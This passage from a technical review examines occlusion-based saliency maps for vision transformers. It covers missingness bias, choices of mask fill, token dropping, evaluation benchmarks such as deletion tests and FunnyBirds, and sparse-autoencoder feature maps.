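LIME hides many regions at once, so a sliding mask may not be equally sensitive to the fill colour. Running the same check on a one-patch map with eight colours takes only 1,568 masked runs, and the overlap between the eight maps would show how much a particular result depends on the fill.

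### Brain scans that turned healthy

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found a clear case of masking itself changing a transformer's predictions, although Jain and colleagues' results could suggest that transformers are largely unaffected by this problem. They fine-tuned ViT-B/16, the Base model with 16-pixel patches, to sort brain scans into three kinds of tumour and "no tumour". In their example, the model recognised a tumour in the full scan and also from a selection of the relevant patches. When they blacked out irrelevant patches instead, the prediction changed to "no tumour", although the tumour was still visible. Masking also shifted predictions towards "no tumour" across the dataset, even when the masks spared the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be.

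Sridhar and colleagues measure missingness bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class with and without masking. Let $q_c$ be the share of intact images that the model assigns to class $c$, and $q'_c$ the share after masking. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

$$D = \sum_c q'_c \log \frac{q'_c}{q_c}.$$

$D$ is zero if masking doesn't change the share of images the model assigns to each class. If a model classifies 50% of the intact scans and 90% of the masked scans as healthy, then $D = 0.9 \ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37$.

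Because $D$ uses only the totals, it can miss bias completely. If masking changed 100 predictions from tumour to healthy and another 100 from healthy to tumour, $D$ would be zero. $D$ can also overstate bias, because random masks sometimes hide the tumour itself, and "healthy" is then a reasonable prediction from what remains.

Their remedy, MCal, leaves the model as it is and corrects its logits $z$ with a linear formula:

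$$R(z) = Wz + b.$$

Sridhar and colleagues choose the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ so that the corrected prediction for a masked image matches the model's original prediction for the intact one. The training problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one, and fitting took at most five seconds. The correction has 20 parameters for four classes but just over a million for ImageNet's 1000, so they recommend a simpler matrix when there are many classes. They also fit a separate correction for each fraction of the image hidden, because the bias depends strongly on that fraction.

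The table gives the measured bias on one of their three collections of medical images.

| Version of the transformer | Missingness bias |
|---|---|
| Unmodified, black patches | 0.170 |
| Mean colour instead of black | 0.097 |
| Attention blocked to the hidden patches | 0.150 |
| MCal | 0.0088 |

Blocking attention to hidden patches, which has the same purpose as dropping their tokens, removed only about an eighth of the measured bias here. Changing the mask colour removed more, and MCal did far better than either. Retraining the model on masked images worked best on the brain scans, with a bias of 0.00067. It also usually beat a version of MCal that used one correction for every masking fraction.

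The weak result for blocked attention is hard to reconcile with Jain and colleagues' findings, but the measure may explain part of the difference. If the mask hides the tumour, the remaining patches cannot show it under any method of removal, and the prediction should change. MCal can still restore the original class shares because it learned to reproduce predictions for intact scans. Its low score therefore shows that it corrected the shares, but not that it isolated the effect of lost content.

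Sridhar and colleagues also report that the correction improved accuracy at every masking fraction and helped LIME and SHAP (a family of methods based on Shapley values) pick out patches that better preserved the prediction on their own. They did not test a sliding mask. For a map of logit drops, the vector $b$ would change every drop by the same amount, so only $W$ could change the regions' ranking, by mixing in the logits of other classes. A researcher could fit the correction at the single fraction of the image that the sliding mask hides. The training target is a reason for caution because it rewards a correction for making the model's outputs on masked images match those on intact images, even when the mask hides the evidence.

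### What to put under the mask

Every fill relies on an assumption about what the model will treat as absent.

| Fill | Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Black or another fixed colour | The model treats this colour as empty | The edges are sharp, and the colour may mean something, as black does in a scan |
| Mean colour of the dataset | An average pixel is neutral | A flat square is still an unusual object |
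| Mean colour of the covered region | Only the detail matters | Small or uniform regions hardly change |
| Blur | Only fine detail matters | Coarse shapes and colours survive |
| Random noise | No structure means no evidence | Noise is itself a texture |
| Content from other images | Typical content is neutral | It can bring in foreign objects and visible seams |
| Generated content | Plausible content is neutral | The generator may restore what was hidden or add something new |

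"Zero" can mean either black or the dataset's mean colour. Many programs subtract the mean colour before running the model, and a pixel set to zero after that step has the mean colour. When Jain and colleagues repeated their ResNet-50 tests with the mean colour, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel, the results closely matched those for black.

Filling each region with its own mean colour hides less information than filling every region with one fixed colour. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight colouring schemes and found that the mean-colour fill changed the model's prediction less than any single fixed colour did. The problem grew as the regions got smaller, because small regions are more uniform. If a map is made by masking one patch at a time, a patch of clear sky would look almost the same before and after masking, however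 important it was to the prediction.

Blur reduced ResNet-50's bias in Jain and colleagues' tests but did not eliminate it. Part of the reduction may reflect weaker masking, since the researchers could still roughly identify the subject of photographs blurred all over. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) found another problem with blur, which was that some trained agents confused the blurred spot with the location of their target. The study replaced the blur with the matching part of an average image, computed from many frames of the task. That works when every frame shows a similar scene, but an average of ImageNet photographs would be close to a plain colour.

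*IBO* (2024), a paper on microscope images of tissue, describes filling the masked square with pixel values drawn from the image's own histogram. The square then has the image's mix of brightness but none of its spatial structure. The paper instead proposes inpainting, in which a generative model fills the square with synthetic tissue. Tissue suits inpainting because neighbouring areas often look alike.

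Photographs of objects are harder to repaint. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) used the image generator Stable Diffusion to repaint regions as the model's second-choice class. It had to exclude classes that the generator draws badly, especially fine-grained ones, and to repaint whole 16-pixel patches because the generator handled isolated pixels poorly. It also repainted at most half of the image, since beyond that the generator often just added another object. A sliding mask covers much less of the image, so a good generator may instead restore what was hidden. If most of a dog is visible, it may paint the missing ear back in, and the model's score will drop only slightly even though the ear mattered.

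The choice of fill can change both individual saliency maps and comparisons between saliency methods. Bluecher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) studied this problem in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, using 40 ways of hiding content.

### Sampling many replacements

Instead of trusting one fill, a researcher can try several and average the outputs. Zintgraf and colleagues did this in 2017 with a method called prediction difference analysis. For each position of the window $W$, they drew $S$ possible replacements $w_1, \dots, w_S$ and estimated the class probability without the original content as

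$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus W}) \approx \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} p(c \mid x_{\setminus W}, w_s).$$

The window's score is the drop in log-odds from the original image to this average. They used ten samples because they saw no significant difference with more.

The replacements came from two sampling methods. Marginal sampling copies the same window from other images in the dataset. Conditional sampling uses a multivariate normal distribution to draw pixels that fit the surroundings, which are taken from a slightly larger square around the window. If the window is 10 pixels wide and the square is 14, the new content depends on just 96 neighbouring pixels.

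With conditional sampling, a region scores high only if it matters to the class and is hard to predict from its neighbours. In a picture of a saxophone, marginal sampling gave high scores to pixels that were easy to predict, while conditional sampling produced more concentrated maps. Zintgraf and colleagues prefer the conditional maps. But conditional sampling adds another possible reason for a low score, besides redundancy between distant regions. The model may rely on a stretch of smooth metal that scores low because the sampler restores it each time.

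The method was also slow. Taking ten samples at every position of a 10-pixel window in a 224-pixel image requires 462,250 runs of the network, which took 20 to 70 minutes per image on the three convolutional networks in the study. *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* (2018) adds that a normal distribution fitted to a small neighbourhood does not account for the rest of the image, even though the same local texture can mean different things in different scenes.

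Marginal sampling is easy to adapt to a transformer, since it needs only a stock of other images. Ten replacements for each of the 196 patches would take only 1,960 runs. A large spread among the ten outputs for a patch would show that the score depends on what replaced it.

### Transformer Input Sampling

Token dropping also works with masks that hide many regions at once. In *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling*, Englebert, Stassin and colleagues combine it with masks taken from the model's activations, similar to those in ViT-CX. They collect the patch tokens' activations from every layer and group them by similarity into 1,024 clusters. Each cluster centre becomes a mask that keeps the 98 tokens with the highest values and drops the other 98. The model then runs on each set of 98 tokens plus the class token.

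If $w_j$ is the class probability with mask $j$, and $M_{ij}$ is one when that mask keeps token $i$ and zero otherwise, the score of patch $i$ is

$$S(i) = \frac{\sum_j w_j M_{ij}}{\sum_j M_{ij}}.$$

As in RISE, a patch's score is the average output over the runs that included it, but this method drops tokens instead of painting over pixels. Dropping half of the tokens also makes each run faster, and Englebert and colleagues got good results with as few as 128 masks.

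The method scored 0.10 on deletion and 0.52 on insertion, compared with 0.16 and 0.46 for RISE, on 5,000 ImageNet images with the Base transformer. The tests used the mean colour as the fill. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of token dropping, because RISE also uses random masks instead of masks guided by activations. Running the same 1,024 masks with dropped tokens and with painted pixels would separate the effect of token dropping from the effect of mask choice.

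Even when image content is removed cleanly, the choice of output can cause problems. For a photograph labelled "kite" in the dataset, the model gave "bald eagle" a probability of 0.998 and "kite" 0.0004. The map for "bald eagle" highlighted the bird, while the map for "kite" highlighted the background, probably because hiding the bird weakened the competing class. Removing the softmax made such maps highlight the bird again, but also made them less specific to the class.

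### Weighting masked images by how typical they look

Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, accept that masked images look odd and try to adjust for it afterwards. They train a separate network to judge how typical an image is, based on how closely its features match those of the nearest class. They then scale the result so that the original image gets $s = 1$ and a completely grey one gets $s = 0$. For the sliding mask, the adjusted score is

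$$d_k^{+} = p(x) - s_k\, p(x_{\setminus W_k}) = d_k + (1 - s_k)\, p(x_{\setminus W_k}).$$

The right-hand side shows that the score rises as the masked image looks less typical. Suppose a mask lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.85 and the masked image has a typicality of 0.6. The ordinary drop is 0.05 and the adjusted one is 0.39, nearly all of it from the penalty. If the image looks odd because of the mask, the penalty inflates the score of the region underneath. Multiplying the whole drop by $s_k$ would instead reduce the score to 0.03. Neither version is reliable, because hiding the object also makes an image look less like any class, so $s_k$ partly measures lost content.

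The results are mixed. Qiu and colleagues slid a 50-pixel mask over images from two datasets and tested two convolutional networks. The adjustment improved the deletion score in one of the four combinations of network and dataset and worsened it in the other three. With the adjustment, the map's brightest point fell on the object more often for both networks on ImageNet, but less often for both on the other dataset. The 39 participants in their user study clearly preferred the adjusted maps, but this only suggests that the maps look plausible to people, and the test images were chosen from those on which the two methods visibly differed.

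### What token dropping leaves unsolved

For a standard vision transformer, token dropping is the most direct way to avoid choosing a fill for the masked region. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) states that token dropping removes image regions without causing missingness bias, but the results on medical images show that this does not always hold.

A set of 195 tokens with one patch missing can still be unfamiliar input, because the model may never have been trained on images with such gaps. The attention that would have gone to the missing patch shifts to the others. ViT-S performed well without retraining, but Covert and colleagues fine-tuned their classifier for such input. Fine-tuning makes the input familiar, but the resulting map explains a slightly different model.

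Token dropping works only on whole patches, so Jain and colleagues drop every token that a mask touches. A 17-pixel mask then removes 1,024 pixels instead of 289, and a 65-pixel mask removes an 80-by-80-pixel square. Even a 3-pixel mask would remove at least one full patch, so the smallest of the recipe's three mask sizes would lose its purpose.

Removing tokens also requires access to them. A researcher who can only send images to a model and read its output has to paint over pixels instead. Even with full access, many newer designs don't accept an arbitrary set of tokens. Englebert and colleagues note that their method doesn't apply directly to Swin, which computes attention within local windows and merges neighbouring tokens in deeper layers. Handling a gap in Swin would require either filling it or changing the model.

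When both methods are possible, making a one-patch map with each takes 196 extra runs. If a region scores high when its pixels are blacked out but near zero when its token is dropped, the black square probably caused the high score. Agreement between the maps is weaker evidence, because both kinds of masked input may be unfamiliar to the model in the same places.

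## Benchmarks against other saliency methods

In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues published a comparison of 13 saliency methods on eight image classifiers. They used the same 1,000 photographs for every classifier, taken from ImageNet-S, a part of ImageNet with exact object outlines. Each map explained the class that the model predicted. Three of the methods used masking (the sliding mask, RISE and LIME), six used gradients, two were kinds of class activation map, and two were based on attention. The attention-based methods worked on only one of the models, the standard Base transformer ViT-B/16.

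ResNet-50 was the only purely convolutional network. The other six models belonged to the newer families described earlier: Swin-B (attention within windows), PVT-v2 (fewer tokens to attend to), MaxViT-S (local attention plus a sparse global grid), MobileViT-v2 (convolutions combined with attention) and two sizes of EfficientViT (an attention formula that needs less computation than softmax).

### Where the highest score falls

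The pointing game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel in a map lies inside the object's bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle that contains the object. The score is the share of images where it does. Most of the objects were large, so a random point landed in the box in 61% of the images.

| Model | Sliding mask | RISE | LIME | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
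| ViT-B/16 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Swin-B | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

The sliding mask beat RISE on seven of the eight models, but its advantage over chance varied greatly. It covered 87% of the distance between chance and a perfect score on ResNet-50, 38% on ViT-B/16 and 13% on MaxViT-S. Grad-CAM did better on most models but fell below chance on the larger EfficientViT. Across pairs of models, the rank correlation between the orderings of methods averaged 0.35, so a method's rank on a convolutional network is a poor guide to its rank on a transformer.

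The benchmark does not show that Grad-CAM generally locates objects better than the sliding mask. Its significance test has only eight observations, one per model, so it can detect only large differences. Only two methods, both based on simple gradients, ranked significantly below the best one.

The bounding box is also easy to hit, so Nishankar and colleagues prefer a stricter measure, the share of a map's total score that falls inside the exact outline of the object. A random map would get 0.18. Grad-CAM's score on Swin-B fell from 1.00 on the bounding-box test to 0.51 on this one, and no method exceeded 0.60 on any model. They did not test the masking methods, including the sliding mask, because of the computation required. Even a correct sliding-mask map would score below 1.00, because a square that straddles the object's edge also gives credit to the background it covers.

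Two choices in the set-up may have affected the sliding mask's results. The benchmark took absolute values before scoring, so the highest-scoring pixel could lie in a region that counted against the predicted class. It also used Captum, whose averaging can exaggerate scores near the image border.

### Why a map on the object can be unfaithful

Li and colleagues state that the pointing game assumes a well-trained model bases its prediction on the object itself. If the model relies on the background, a faithful map fails the test. A map can also pass without depending on the model at all. For example, a bright spot at the centre of every image would land in most of the boxes, since the objects tend to be large and central.

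Some existing methods produce maps that barely depend on the model. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test that replaces a model's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer. It reports that some methods still produce sensible-looking maps when every weight is random, and that some of these maps resemble edge detection. An object's edges lie on the object, so such a map could score well for locating the object.

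An occlusion map is computed from the model's output, but it could still partly reflect the image's brightness rather than what the model has learned. A black square changes a bright region more than a dark one, so even an untrained network might produce a map with a recognisable outline. Researchers can check for this by giving the model random weights, making the map again and comparing it with the original.

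Li and colleagues also describe a dataset by Yang and Kim that does not assume a saliency map should always highlight the object. Yang and Kim pasted objects into unrelated scenes, so that the same pictures could be used to train one model to name the object and another to name the scene. A faithful saliency method should give the object more importance for the first model than for the second, whereas a method that only finds objects would give it equal importance for both.

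The pointing game therefore can't show whether the sliding mask scores 0.76 on ViT-B/16 because the maps are inaccurate, because the transformer uses the background more than ResNet-50 does, or because the object contains redundant evidence.

### Stability and faithfulness scores

To measure stability, Nishankar and colleagues altered each image slightly, three times, and recorded the largest change in the map. They measured faithfulness in two ways. For the faithfulness correlation, they changed 20 random sets of 224 pixels per image and correlated the effect on the output with the map's total score for each set. For the faithfulness estimate, they hid pixels in groups of 448, ordered by saliency score, and correlated the scores with the drops in output. The table gives the results for ViT-B/16.

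| Method | Change in map (lower is more stable) | Faithfulness correlation | Faithfulness estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding mask | 0.995 | 0.001 | 0.079 |
| RISE | 0.186 | −0.006 | 0.089 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.939 | −0.001 | 0.013 |
| AttnLRP | 0.926 | −0.009 | −0.025 |

RISE was much more stable than the sliding mask, but its maps were also the most evenly spread, and a nearly flat map has little room to change. Attention rollout was more stable still, at 0.090, but its maps hardly located anything. Grad-CAM's poor figure is doubtful, because its average fell from 1.94 to 0.27 when Nishankar and colleagues repeated the test on 100 images with different software and a slightly different choice of layer.

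The faithfulness correlation did not differ significantly between methods (p = 0.57), but the test was too weak to show that the maps were equally faithful. It removes 224 pixels at random across 196 patches, or about one per patch, so it almost never removes anything a person would call a region. With only 20 repetitions, correlations between two unrelated quantities would have a standard deviation of about 0.23 by chance, and the typical variation between images was 0.234.

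RISE and the sliding mask had the two highest scores on the faithfulness estimate among the methods tested on ViT-B/16. Their lead was small and did not hold on every model. The sliding mask's score ranged from −0.045 on Swin-B to 0.234 on the smaller EfficientViT, and the differences between methods narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055). Absolute values also give high scores to regions whose removal raises the output, which distorts this measure as it does the deletion test.

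### Running times

The sliding mask was by far the slowest method, averaging 11.0 seconds per image, compared with 1.49 for LIME, 0.67 for RISE and 0.027 for Grad-CAM. AttnLRP took 0.057 seconds on ViT-B/16. Nishankar and colleagues conclude from these figures that masking methods offer little practical benefit for the time they take.

The sliding mask took 16 times as long as RISE, which is surprising because a one-patch map needs only 196 masked runs and RISE usually needs thousands. The paper does not give the mask size or the stride. Its abstract links to the code, but according to a footnote the code will be released only after the paper is accepted. Grad-CAM takes roughly one forward and one backward pass, and about 400 such computations would fit in the sliding mask's 11 seconds. That time is therefore consistent with a few hundred masked images run one at a time, or many more run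 in batches. Without the mask size and stride, it is little help in estimating how long a one-patch map would take.

Settings can be hard to reconstruct even when a paper gives them. Qiu and colleagues report a 50-pixel mask, a stride of 3 pixels and 2,025 masks for each 224-pixel image, but a stride of 3 would give 3,481 positions. A stride of 4 gives 2,025.

### Tests that reward maps made by masking

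Deletion and insertion tests avoid the problem with bounding boxes because they score a map using only the model's output. But they work by masking, which gives an advantage to maps made by masking in the same way. A deletion test that removes one patch at a time starts by covering the patch with the highest score and recording the output. A one-patch sliding mask has already measured this for every patch. If both use the same fill and patch grid and measure the same output, no other map can produce a larger first drop.

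In a test of this kind, *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) sets the 196 patches of a vision transformer to zero one by one, once from most to least important and once in the reverse order, and scores a map by the difference between the two areas. The four methods in its results use attention, gradients or relevance propagation, so none of them has the advantage that a sliding mask would have if it set one patch to zero.

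For a linear model, the advantage extends to the whole test. Write the model as $f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, where $x_i$ is the brightness of region $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. Replacing region $i$ with a fill of brightness $r$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - r)$, whatever else is hidden. The sliding mask measures these drops, and removing the regions with the largest drops first gives the lowest possible curve. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a fill of zero. With that fill, occlusion, RISE and two gradient methods all produce the best order.

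Changing the fill can change which deletion order is best. Suppose the output is $1 + x_A - 2x_B$, where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the brightness of patches A and B, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Patch A is bright, at 0.9, and patch B is dark, at 0.2, which is evidence for the class. Covering A with black lowers the output by 0.9, while covering B with black raises it by 0.4 because the patch becomes darker. With mid-grey, at 0.5, covering A lowers the output by 0.4 and covering B lowers it by 0.6. The table shows the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

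| | Map made with black (A first) | Map made with grey (B first) |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion test with black | 0.93 | 1.58 |
| Deletion test with grey | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Each map scores higher than the other on the test that uses its own fill. Both maps are correct, since each shows the effect of covering a patch with its own fill. The test therefore partly measures whether the map and the test use the same fill.

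Picard and colleagues also analyse a test that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel. The best order for changing pixels then depends only on the weights, not on pixel brightness. They conclude that this order runs from the largest weight to the smallest, as in a gradient map. That appears to be backwards, because the noise brightens pixels on average and so raises the output most where the weight is largest. Their broader argument still holds, since neither order is generally the best when pixels are replaced with black.

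In a real transformer, the sliding mask is guaranteed an advantage only at the first deletion step. Later steps also depend on interactions between patches, which a one-patch map doesn't measure. This is how ViT-CX, which hides many regions at once, could do better than the sliding mask on deletion in the tests by Xie and colleagues. Matching the fill gives a map an advantage but doesn't guarantee a better score.

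Experiments by Qiu and colleagues show how much a saliency method can gain when the benchmark shares its assumptions. They adjusted both RISE and the deletion test to account for how unusual masked images look. On ResNet-50, the adjusted RISE improved on the original by 14% in the ordinary deletion test and by 25% in the adjusted one. On VGG16, the improvements were 7% and 16%.

Some newer methods use the tests as a training target. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network to produce maps that score well on deletion and insertion. High scores on these tests show that the training worked, but evidence that the maps are faithful has to come from elsewhere. *SEAMS* raises a related problem, because Trędowicz and colleagues search for each mask by hiding parts of the image and then evaluate the result with insertion and deletion.

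Tied scores are another source of error in deletion tests. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) reports that between 6% and 50% of the pixels in some of its maps had a score of exactly zero. After the test has removed all the other pixels, the order in which it removes these depends on how the software breaks ties. A sliding-mask map made of 16×16-pixel blocks has 256 tied pixels in every block, so a deletion test should remove whole blocks.

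### ShapBPT and the Swin experiment

In *ShapBPT*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) tested masking methods on a Swin transformer. Their own method masks regions that follow the colours and shapes in the image. It merges neighbouring pixels of similar colour, two regions at a time, until one region covers the whole image, and records the merges as a tree. It then works down the tree, always splitting the region with the highest total score, until it has used its budget of 100, 500 or 1,000 masked runs.

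When a region $T$ splits into $T_1$ and $T_2$ while the regions in $Q$ are visible, the score of a pixel $i$ in $T_1$ is

$$\Omega_i(Q, T) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q \cup T_2,\, T_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q,\, T_1).$$

The first term measures the effect of $T_1$ with its neighbour visible, and the second measures it with the neighbour hidden. If the two halves are redundant, the terms are 0 and 1, so each half gets a total of ½, shared among its pixels, whereas a sliding mask gives it zero.

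On 621 ImageNet-S photographs, ShapBPT scored best on insertion, deletion and two measures of overlap with the object's outline. Rashid and colleagues compared it with other methods, including LIME, several gradient methods and an existing method that applies the same formula to rectangles, but did not test a sliding mask. They report that every other method they tested produced confused maps that gave a lot of importance to the background, and suggest that transformers are hard to analyse by masking because they are so robust to it.

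The fairest comparison for ShapBPT is with the rectangle-based method, because both use the same formula and hide pixels in the same way. Any advantage from matching the test therefore applies to both, and ShapBPT's better result should come from the shape of its regions. ShapBPT also did better than the rectangles on ViT-B/16, with 593 images. The comparison with gradient methods is less fair, because the insertion and deletion scores use the same masking function as ShapBPT. A map that stays on the object is an improvement only if Swin ignores the background.

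Rashid and colleagues also tested an artificial model whose output is the fraction of the object in view. ShapBPT again beat the rectangles at every budget they compared. They call this experiment fully unbiased because the correct map is known, but that map is a filled-in silhouette, which suits a method that follows edges. The model is also additive, so a one-patch sliding mask would measure exactly how much of the object each patch contains, and the test has none of the redundancy that makes real transformers difficult.

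### Testing with several fills

One response to circularity is to repeat the test with different fills and trust only the results that hold across them. Picard and colleagues did this for a transformer with 16-pixel patches, using nine fills and 6,000 maps. The ranking of methods on deletion depended on the fill as much as it had for ResNet-50. The ranking on insertion was steadier, but not completely stable.

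They argue that the steadiness of insertion is misleading. An insertion test starts from an image made entirely of fill, and about 80% of the score came from images that were unlike the model's training data, judging by its internal activations. The test may mainly reward maps that quickly turn a strange image into a recognisable one.

Bluecher and colleagues proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to make rankings less dependent on the fill. Picard and colleagues tried this on ResNet-50 with 12 methods and ten fills, and the rankings still changed with the fill. They attribute the difference to the earlier study leaving out the fills that remove the most information.

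They propose a fill designed for each model. They adjust an image until the activations entering the model's last layer are close to zero, so that it contains as little evidence as possible for any class. This fill removed more information than the standard fills and stayed closer to what the model has learned. They advise against using generated content in such tests. If a model recognises huskies by the snow, a generator will replace snow with more snow, and may replace the dog with snow as well.

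*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* repaints regions of an image as the model's second-choice class and measures whether the model's prediction shifts towards that class. General damage to the image is unlikely to favour that class, so the test helps separate the effect of lost evidence from the effect of an odd-looking image. The paper also uses randomly chosen pixels as a control.

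Comparing a saliency map with a random control is not enough to evaluate it. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that removing pixels in random order also reduces a model's output, partly because it leaves the remaining pixels isolated. Random removal scatters holes across the image, while removal guided by a saliency map usually takes out compact areas, so the two damage the image differently.

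### Retraining on masked images

According to Picard and colleagues, Sara Hooker and colleagues also objected that when masking lowers a model's accuracy, the cause could be either lost information or unfamiliar input. To separate the two by retraining, a researcher masks the pixels that a saliency method ranks as most important in all the training and test images, trains a new model on the masked images, and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on masked images, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information.

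Benchmarks that retrain the model on masked images score the maps using a different model from the one they explain. If an image contains two goldfish and the original model relied on only one, a faithful map marks that one. When it is masked, the retrained model can learn to use the other, so its accuracy stays high and the faithful map gets a poor score. The masks can also reveal the class, since a goldfish-shaped hole suggests a goldfish. Retraining therefore tests whether a method finds all the information in the data that is useful for the task, rather than the information the original model used.

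### FunnyBirds, a test with known causes

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids painted masks by using computer-drawn birds. Each of 50 invented species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The drawing program can produce the same bird in the same scene without its beak. Half of the training images had parts removed at random, so a bird without a beak resembles images the model was trained on. The maps explain the same model that is tested.

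The researchers tested ViT-B/16 and two convolutional networks. For each bird, they removed one part at a time and recorded the change in the logit. The "part ranking" column shows how well the ranking of these changes matches the ranking of the parts in the saliency map, where 0.5 means no correlation and 1 means perfect agreement. The "keep" column gives the share of birds whose prediction stayed the same when only the parts marked important remained, and the "remove" column gives the share whose prediction changed when those parts were removed. The last column shows how often a map made for another species highlighted the parts that the bird shares with that species, where 0.5 is chance.

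| Method on ViT-B/16 | Part ranking | Keep | Remove | Right parts for the species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| LIME | – | 0.96 | 0.96 | – |
| Grad-CAM | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

RISE scored 0.79 for ranking the parts on the transformer, higher than any other method, although this corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.58. Its lead is modest, since scores on this measure changed by up to 0.03 when the researchers retrained the transformer. On ResNet-50, RISE scored just 0.56. RISE did worse at picking out a complete set of important parts, and Hesse and colleagues think this may be because its maps are coarse and the parts are small. LIME did much better at that, but the version they used only marks regions as important or not, so it can't rank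 them.

Hesse and colleagues also estimate a much longer running time for RISE than the August 2026 benchmark measured. They estimate that evaluating it on 2,500 images would take about 50 hours on a fast graphics card, or 72 seconds per image, compared with 0.67 seconds per map in the benchmark. Each bird needs several maps, but that alone is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference, so the number of masks probably matters too.

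FunnyBirds did not include a sliding mask. RISE's results are only a rough substitute, because RISE hides many regions at once and a sliding mask hides one. A sliding mask might do well on part ranking for the wrong reason, because the correct answer in that test is the effect of removing one part while everything else stays visible. A sliding mask measures the same thing, apart from its square shape and its fill. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this answer treats the model as if it processed each part separately. If a bird's beak and tail are each enough to identify it, removing either one changes little, so a map that leaves both blank would count as correct.

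The other measures are better at catching this error. If a map leaves out both the beak and the tail, the "keep" test redraws the bird without them, and the prediction is likely to change. If a sliding mask scored well on part ranking but poorly on the "keep" test, the difference would show the effect of redundancy. FunnyBirds could measure this effect without painting over any part of the test images.

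## Maps for features inside a transformer

A sliding mask works for any number that a model computes, so the procedure is nearly the same for a feature inside the transformer as for a class score. The researcher runs the model as far as the layer of interest, records how active the feature is, covers part of the image and records the activation again. Zeiler and Fergus did this in 2013 for one filter of their convolutional network. In a transformer, a feature has a separate activation at every token, so the researcher has to choose which activation to track. Self-attention can also carry information from any patch to any token, so the researcher can't assume that the feature is active at the same location as the part of the image that activated it.

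### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons, meaning single numbers in a token's vector, are hard to explain because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that the model represents more features than the vector has numbers, so features have to share neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them. It rewrites a token's vector $h$ as a combination of a few features chosen from a large set:

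$$z = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

In these formulas $z$ holds the feature activations, not logits as before. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and $\hat{h}$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of $h$. Each row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ acts as a detector for one feature. Training adjusts the matrices and the offsets $b$ to minimise

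$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

where the first term preserves the information in $h$ and the second pushes most activations to zero.

Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the eleventh of the 12 layers of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. Each token had 768 numbers, and the autoencoder had 49,152 features. The autoencoder processes one token at a time, so for each image every feature has one activation for the class token and one for each of the 196 patches. The patch activations form an activation map when arranged on the patch grid.

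The same set of masked runs works for all of these features. Covering each patch in turn produces 196 × 197 token vectors, or about 30 million numbers. A researcher who saves these vectors can compute a map for any feature later. Saving every feature activation instead would take 1.9 billion numbers.

Features found in this way may not correspond to anything a person would name. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, call them candidate features because they can change from one training run to the next, split into several related features or mix different things. But when Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, asked people to rate how interpretable features and neurons were without telling them which was which, the features scored higher at every layer.

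### Which activation to track

Write $z_i(x)$ for the activation of the chosen feature at token $i$. When the mask is at position $k$, the drop at that token is

$$D_{ki} = z_i(x) - z_i(x_{\setminus W_k}).$$

A one-patch mask therefore gives a 196-by-196 table of drops, which the researcher has to reduce to a single map. The researcher can follow the feature at a fixed token, usually the one where it was most active in the original image, or follow its maximum or mean over all tokens.

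Researchers already use each of these to summarise features. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) starts from the most active token. *D-Scope* (2026), a study of transformers that generate images, takes the largest activation in each image and treats the patch around it as the feature's visual evidence. Kim, Kim and colleagues average over tokens, reasoning that many tokens encode similar features.

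The choice can change which patch looks most important. Suppose an image has four patches, and a feature's activations at their tokens are 4, 3, 1 and 0. The activations at tokens 1 and 2 also depend on context from patch 3.

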